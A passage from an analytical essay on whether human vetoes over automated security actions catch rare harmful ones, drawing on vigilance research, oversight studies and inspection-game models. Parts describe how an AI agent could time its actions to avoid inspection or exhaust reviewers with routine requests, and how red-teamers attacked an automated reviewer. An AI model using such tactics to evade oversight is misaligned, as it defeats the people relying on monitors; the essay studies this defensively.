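- **What people know.** Participants who kept seeing dangerous commands would soon guess the purpose of the study. Both groups should therefore hear at the start that they are looking for dangerous commands, and practise on the same examples until they can recognise them.
- **Trust in the agent.** Frequent dangerous commands would also make the agent look unreliable. The researchers could avoid this by saying truthfully that they had inserted the dangerous commands themselves.
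- **Expectations.** People who miss most dangerous commands, and never hear about it, won't discover that such commands are common. The researchers should announce the share in advance, as Epping and colleagues did when they varied the share of abnormal cells from 10% to 90%.
- **Stakes.** Participants in both groups should lose the same amount of money for approving a dangerous command, and a smaller amount for refusing a safe one.

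The researchers would need to use commands that experts agree are dangerous. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, reviewers agreed only moderately on which of 125 agent actions were risky (a kappa of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). The researchers would also have to count refusals of harmless commands, a figure that Anthropic's announcement left out.

The number of participants the experiment needs depends on the size of the effect. If making dangerous commands common raised the catch rate from 40% to 60%, an experiment with about 100 people in each group would have a four-in-five chance of detecting the increase. Detecting a rise from 14% to 20% with the same probability would take about 600 people in each group, slightly more in total than Anthropic recruited.

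Splitting both groups again would test two features of real oversight. Half of the participants could hear about their mistakes, since feedback changes the effect so much in the laboratory. Half could have a veto window instead of an approval button. Yan suggests, but did not test, a similar short countdown for reversible actions, during which the user can cancel. With the window, the experiment would also show how many harmful actions go through because nobody responded.

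## Would a human veto catch the rare harmful defensive action? The argument, premise by premise

An organisation that lets its security software act unless somebody objects is relying on that person to stop the rare harmful action. The argument against relying on them has five premises:

1. Harmful actions will be rare among the actions the supervisor sees.
2. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare.
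3. This is true of judging actions as well as of searching pictures.
4. The veto window is too short for the supervisor to make up for it.
5. No known remedy restores a reliable catch rate.

If all five premises hold, the veto is not a dependable safeguard, whether a harmful action comes from a software error or from a rogue AI that has influenced the defence.

Several authors make parts of this argument. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, write that automation leaves people least prepared for the cases where oversight matters most, including rare events. They build on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 "irony of automation", which is that the more a machine does, the less able its operator is to step in. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, applies the point to AI governance, arguing that reviewers check less when errors are rare and so miss a disproportionate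 share of them.

Mitchell and her co-authors would keep human review but want developers and employers to support overseers better. Naito would also keep it, but would limit how much work reaches reviewers.

### Harmful actions will be rare on the supervisor's screen

This is true if the supervisor sees everything the software does, but an organisation can choose what to show. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends layering oversight by stakes, so that people monitor most of what the software does but make the decision themselves only when it exceeds a certain value or affects somebody vulnerable. Security software could likewise isolate laptops automatically, but hold any action against a critical server or a group of administrators until a person has reviewed it.

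Suppose that 200 of Supervisor B's 10,000 actions have such a high impact, and that eight of the ten harmful actions are among them. If B reviews only these 200, the prevalence of harmful actions on B's screen rises from 0.1% to 4%. If B caught 60% of the eight, as the drivers watching for road hazards did at that prevalence, B would stop about five of the ten harmful actions. The two outside the 200 would go through without anybody seeing them.

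The example assumes that harmful actions are concentrated among the high-impact ones. If the software errs as often on laptops as on servers, 200 high-impact actions a month will include a harmful one only about once every five months, and prevalence stays at 0.1%. An adversary's harmful actions are more likely to be concentrated among the high-impact ones, because locking out an administrator does more damage than locking out an intern. But an adversary might also cause damage through many small actions that no person reviews.

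Higher prevalence may not help much either. In Yan's study of an email and shopping assistant, people who saw a larger share of overreaching actions did not block more of them. In *EduPanel* (2026), education experts checked an AI's assessments of teaching videos. About a quarter of the assessments contained planted errors. The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct assessments. But they revised their own ratings only slightly more often when the AI was wrong (21% of cases) than when it was right (17%), so noticing an error hardly affected what they did.

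Showing people fewer actions could also help by saving their attention. *Oversight Has a Capacity* simulates a reviewer who makes no mistakes in the first 25 reviews and then becomes steadily less reliable. When the software sent this reviewer all 125 actions in a deliberately difficult set, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. When it sent only the riskiest 64% of actions, that figure fell to 42%. The simulation assumes this pattern of fatigue, so it doesn't show how much real reviewers tire.

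An organisation can therefore make the first premise false for part of the stream. Harmful actions are then somewhat more common among those people review, and reviewers have much more time, but the remaining actions get no human review.

### Rarity raises the miss rate

The best objection here is that the effect shrinks or disappears when people get no feedback, as studies by Caruso and colleagues and by Cox found, and a supervisor seldom learns promptly whether it was right to let an action proceed.

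But people can also learn that targets are rare by being told. In 2026, psychologists at Kyoto University published two experiments in which students searched for a T among Ls. The students got no feedback, but the researchers told them before each block of displays whether targets would be common or rare. As prevalence fell from 50% to 5%, the miss rate among students who answered "present" or "absent" for every display rose from 9% to 31.5% in the first experiment and from 15.5% to 30.7% in the second. A supervisor who has read the vendor's claim of 99% precision has similarly been told that mistakes are rare.

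The argument also depends less on this premise than it seems to. It requires a low catch rate, and rarity is only one possible cause of that. The programmers in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues missed most silent defects even though a third of their tasks contained one. Some ran only generic checks, some never produced evidence that would have exposed the defect, and others saw such evidence and misread it. A supervisor who made the same mistakes would be unreliable even if harmful actions were common.

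Letting most doubtful actions through may well be the right policy, since correct actions vastly outnumber harmful ones and every false veto may leave a real attack running. But if a sensible supervisor would let most harmful actions pass because stopping them would mean too many false vetoes, the veto is a weak safeguard and the organisation needs some other way to stop them.

### What is true of pictures is true of actions

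*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats monitoring an AI system as a signal detection task, in which the overseer looks for cues that something is wrong. If so, rarity should affect people reviewing alerts as it affects people reading X-rays, but the fact that the same model can describe both tasks is not evidence that it does.

The most direct evidence comes from a study of email attacks, *Hacking The Human* (Sawyer and Hancock, 2018), in which people handled 300 email exchanges in simulated clerical work. Attacks made up 1%, 5% or 20% of the exchanges, depending on the group. They were significantly more likely to succeed at 1%, and accuracy fell along a logarithmic curve as attacks became rarer, as it did for rare items in the airport phone game.

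Sawyer and Hancock call this a "prevalence paradox". As software removes more attacks, people become more likely to miss the ones that remain. The study is only one experiment, and each person in the 1% group met just three attacks. But its task was much closer to a supervisor's work than finding a T among Ls, because it required reading and judgement and its targets were acts by an adversary.

**A grossly destructive action might stand out.** An order to disable every account in a company should be easier to notice than a faint tumour, and its rarity could make it more striking. This is plausible if the supervisor reads each alert, but not if they have stopped reading. Many of Anthropic's testers may have stopped reading before they approved a clearly dangerous command, though a dedicated supervisor should do better than they did.

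Obviously harmful actions are also the easiest to stop without a person. A fixed rule could prevent the software from disabling all administrator accounts at once. The supervisor is needed most for actions whose harm depends on context, such as isolating an ordinary-looking server that a hospital ward relies on. People are bad at spotting this kind of fault. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) found that people who reviewed a log of an agent's steps missed small errors that had a large effect on the result.

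**Workers do sometimes catch a machine's mistakes.** The strongest defence of human review is *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020). The paper studies a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, in the United States, where staff decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. A computer program gives each report a risk score from 1 to 20. For more than a year, a fault fed the program some wrong inputs, so staff unknowingly saw scores that were too high or too low.

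The staff partly compensated for the wrong scores. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they sent for investigation almost 60% of those whose score was wrongly low, compared with about 30% of the rest. Staff needed a manager's approval to decline a report that the program had marked for mandatory investigation, but they still declined 34% of all such reports and 43% of those marked by mistake because their score was too high.

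De-Arteaga and her co-authors think three conditions probably helped. Staff could hear the call and consult the original records, which did not contain the fault. They had time to do so, and they had learned to make these decisions before the program existed. The researchers were analysing past decisions, so they could not test these explanations.

The hotline study deserves weight because staff were making real decisions and did not know that anybody would check those decisions for errors. However, they investigated about 45% of reports, so they were used to giving both answers, unlike a supervisor who vetoes a few actions in a thousand. The difference between declining 43% and 34% of mandatory investigations is also modest.

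The study is the better guide to when a veto could work. A supervisor who can phone the person running the server has independent information, which the software's own alert doesn't provide. In Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, Purdue University economist Alex Moehring says people tend to forget that they and the AI are often looking at the same evidence, and so count it twice. A slightly weaker AI that draws on different evidence can therefore be more useful to them.

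Other reviews are inconclusive. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) cites further cases in which operators caught automated errors, but describes the research as mixed. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticises most work on the subject as either conceptual or based on artificial checking tasks, a limitation that weakens the case both for and against the veto.

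### When silence means consent

If people miss rare targets partly because they say "absent" hundreds of times, a veto might avoid some of the problem, since the supervisor responds only when objecting to an action.

The Kyoto experiments tested this. In each experiment, 20 students answered every display, while another 20 did a "go/no-go" task, in which they pressed a key only if they saw a T and otherwise waited for the display to disappear. In the first experiment, it disappeared after 2 to 2.9 seconds. In the second, the researchers based each student's time limit on how long that student had taken in practice to conclude that a display held no target. These limits initially averaged 3.4 seconds.

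| Experiment | Task | Missed at 50% prevalence | Missed at 5% prevalence |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| First | Answer every display | 9.0% | 31.5% |
| First | Respond only to targets | 15.2% | 24.8% |
| Second | Answer every display | 15.5% | 30.7% |
| Second | Respond only to targets, personal time limit | 3.3% | 11.5% |

The second experiment counts against the pessimistic argument. Students who could stay silent missed far fewer rare targets than students who had to answer every time, and they raised false alarms on less than 1% of displays. Over the 600 displays of the rare-target block, their miss rate went from 12% in the first half to 11% in the second, while the rate for students who had to answer every time rose from 24% to 37%.

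The silent group still showed the low-prevalence effect. Its miss rate rose by 8 percentage points when targets were rare, compared with 15 points in the other group. But the silent group's increase was proportionally larger, since its miss rate rose 3.5-fold while the other group's doubled. The extra viewing time may also explain much of the improvement. In the first experiment, where displays vanished sooner, the two groups did not differ reliably in how many rare targets they missed.

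A more important difference from a veto is that the students started each display themselves by pressing a key, an arrangement the researchers chose to stop attention from drifting. Somebody who has just asked for the next display is probably looking at it. An alert on a supervisor's screen appears and counts down by itself, so silence could mean that the supervisor approves or that they are away from the screen.

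Chan and Chan (2022) removed that protection in *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search*. They asked 44 students to watch 35 discs that kept changing colour and to press the space bar whenever one turned a particular shade of green for two seconds. One 15-minute session contained 60 of these targets and the other only ten. Students missed a larger share of the targets when they were rare, and took longer to respond to those they noticed.

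In a later experiment in the series, Chan and Chan measured alertness by having people detect flashes. Alertness was about the same whether targets were common or rare, so reduced alertness does not seem to explain the extra misses. An organisation could try to keep its supervisors alert by giving them something else to respond to, but this did not improve detection of rare targets in the laboratory lifeguarding study, *The effect of prevalence in a continuous monitoring task*. Half the participants were also asked to report an occasional red circle. The gap between rare and common targets narrowed for them, but only because they missed more of the common ones.

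Rarity therefore seems to matter even when people respond only to targets. The Kyoto results do suggest a better veto design, in which the supervisor calls up each action when ready and has enough time to examine it. But if the software waits for the supervisor to open the alert, the veto is closer to an approval.

### The window leaves no time to make up for it

In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) draw on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory to argue that effective oversight of AI agents requires knowing what the system can do, seeing what it is doing, having control over it, and intervening in time. In their account, a chance to intervene is of little use unless the person has the other three before a small error becomes serious. The 14 seconds between decision and execution in Microsoft's QNET timeline would give a supervisor control, but hardly any chance to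 find out what was happening.

A longer window could help, since small differences in time can matter in simple tasks. In the first Kyoto experiment, silent students missed 24% of targets when the display vanished within 2.4 seconds, and 16.5% when it lasted slightly longer. An organisation could also vary the window by action, allowing a few seconds for isolating a laptop and ten minutes for locking out a group of administrators. CrowdStrike's average intruder took 29 minutes to reach a second system, so a ten-minute wait would often be tolerable, but it would be too long against the fastest, who took 27 seconds.

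The supervisor's working day sets another limit. Naito expresses it as a simple inequality:

V × L ≤ C

V is the number of items that need review, L is the time needed to review one properly, and C is the time reviewers have. If a proper check of a defensive action takes five minutes, checking 10,000 actions a month takes about 833 hours, roughly full-time work for five people. Checking the 200 high-impact actions takes about 17 hours. Long windows are therefore realistic only for a small selection of actions.

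Hiring more reviewers helps only for a while if the number of actions keeps growing. Naito calculates that when the workload grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers delays overload by only 2.6 years. Naito has in mind patent offices, courts and journals, where anyone can submit more work. Security teams are in a similar position because attackers influence how many alerts the teams get.

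Time alone is also not enough. Grunde-McLaughlin and her co-authors designed an interface that spelled out a task's requirements and the assumptions the agent had made. People using it found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not change meaningfully. They apparently did not use the time they saved to look further.

So the fourth premise holds for a short window on every action, but not for a long window on a few. An organisation that chooses the long window accepts some delay in the defensive actions that matter most.

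### No known remedy restores a reliable catch rate

Two laboratory remedies looked especially promising. *Eliminating the Low-Prevalence Effect in Visual Search With a Remarkably Simple Strategy* had people pick the most target-like item in every display, but this strategy still left them hesitant to accept a rare target as real. The probes in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* helped mainly with targets that resembled them, and an organisation can't make a probe that resembles an attack nobody has thought of.

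Probes can also test whether a supervisor is still checking, which avoids this difficulty. Mitchell and her co-authors recommend planting known errors for this purpose, and giving anyone who misses one a break, different work or more training. Missing an obvious planted error shows that a supervisor is not watching, whatever an adversary may be planning, though a supervisor who catches it might still miss something unfamiliar.

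Mitchell and her co-authors also suggest asking people to record their own view before seeing the machine's recommendation, requiring explicit verification before consequential steps, rotating staff, and making sure nobody reviews work they benefit from approving. They think no single measure is sufficient and want organisations to combine them. It is reasonable to hope this would help, but it is untested for rare harmful defensive actions. The fifth premise is safest in the weaker form that nobody has yet demonstrated a remedy that would make such a veto reliable.

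Lessons from known attacks may carry over to new ones better in software than in people. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked the automated reviewer in Claude Code and shared some of the successful attacks with Anthropic, which used them to strengthen the reviewer. Apollo then tried other attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The strengthened reviewer caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. Over both sets of attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Strengthening the reviewer doesn't raise the human catch rate, but it reduces the number of harmful actions that only a human could stop.

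### An adversary chooses when to act

Unlike a tumour, an adversary can choose when and how a harmful action appears, so a catch rate averaged over ordinary shifts may be too optimistic. Mitchell and her co-authors point out that an AI agent able to predict what its overseer is unlikely to inspect could choose its plans, explanations or timing accordingly. An adversary could also make inspection less likely. In the simulation in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, a large volume of routine requests wore out the reviewer before the harmful one arrived. Sending the reviewer fewer routine actions delayed this but did not prevent it.

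Mathematicians have studied the timing problem as an "inspection game". *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) extends Dresher's version, in which an inspector has fewer inspections than periods to inspect. The other player can count the inspections and chooses when, if ever, to break the rules.

Suppose a supervisor can check actions thoroughly in only one hour out of ten. An adversary who cannot tell which hour that is has a 10% chance of picking it, but one who can see that it has ended can act afterwards at no risk. The organisation can prevent this by deciding at random at the start of each hour, with a one-in-ten chance, whether to check thoroughly. The adversary then cannot use past checks to predict the next one. Human alertness is harder to randomise, because anyone can guess that it will be low at the end of a night shift.

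Unlike a tumour, an adversary may also give up. In *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013), an inspected offender is caught with probability λ and pays a fine f, or escapes with probability 1 − λ and keeps a profit l. Breaking the rules is a losing bet when

λ × f > (1 − λ) × l

With a catch rate of 13.6%, a veto deters an attacker only if the loss from being caught is at least about 6.4 times the gain from success. A rogue AI that would lose all its access if anyone discovered it might face a loss that large, so even a weak veto could deter it. A criminal in another country, who loses only one attempt, would hardly be deterred. A veto also imposes no penalty unless somebody investigates the action and works out who induced it.

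### Stopping the first harm and discovering the campaign

The inspection games leave open what a poor catch rate is worth against an adversary who keeps trying. Suppose a supervisor stops 13.6% of harmful actions, the rate at which Anthropic's testers refused dangerous commands, and that each attempt is independent of the others. If q is the catch rate, the chance of at least one catch in n attempts is

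1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

The first harmful action succeeds 86% of the time. The chance that all five attempts succeed is 0.864⁵, or 48%, so the supervisor has a 52% chance of catching at least one. The last column of the table assumes that the organisation stops the campaign as soon as the supervisor catches one action.

| Harmful actions attempted | Chance of at least one catch | Average number that succeed first |
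|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 14% | 0.9 |
| 5 | 52% | 3.3 |
| 10 | 77% | 4.9 |
| 20 | 95% | 6.0 |

The same supervisor can thus be poor at stopping any single harmful action but fairly good at detecting that harmful actions are occurring. With a catch rate of 45%, the supervisor would have a 55% chance of missing the first harmful action, but a 95% chance of catching at least one of five. Which of these matters depends on the harm. If an adversary needlessly isolates one laptop after another, discovering the pattern at the fourth is useful. If the first action locks every administrator out of a hospital's network, the supervisor may have no later opportunity to intervene.

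The 52% depends heavily on independence, which can fail in several ways:

- **The supervisor may be the problem.** Each of Anthropic's testers saw only one dangerous command. The 13.6% could mean that everyone has about a one-in-seven chance of refusing, or that one person in seven always refuses and the others never do. In the second case, five attempts against the same supervisor have only a 13.6% chance of producing a catch. Five attempts against five different supervisors would bring it back to 52%.
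- **The actions may look alike.** Wolfe and Choi (2025), in *Error-prone states in visual search*, describe misses in a simple letter search as largely random with respect to the display, so a second look gets a fresh chance. But the faint letters that Hulleman and colleagues used tended to escape people both times. A supervisor who has judged one well-disguised action to be correct will probably accept the next one like it.
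- **The attempts may come close together.** The mind wandering that Dewis and colleagues measured could last through several alerts, and then one lapse would let all of them through.
- **The supervisor may tire.** Testers who had already seen 50 or more prompts refused only about 5% of dangerous commands. At that rate, the chance of at least one catch in five falls to 23%.

Dependence can also help the defender. If the first harmful action takes a server offline and its users complain, the supervisor will examine the next action against a server much more closely and be more likely to catch it. The organisation may also discover the campaign through the complaints, without the supervisor vetoing anything.

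A veto, however, does not guarantee discovery. Five in six of Supervisor B's vetoes were mistakes, so B's colleagues have good reason to treat the next one the same way and release the action. To use the veto as an alarm, they would have to investigate all 48, including the 40 false ones, before the adversary's next attempt.
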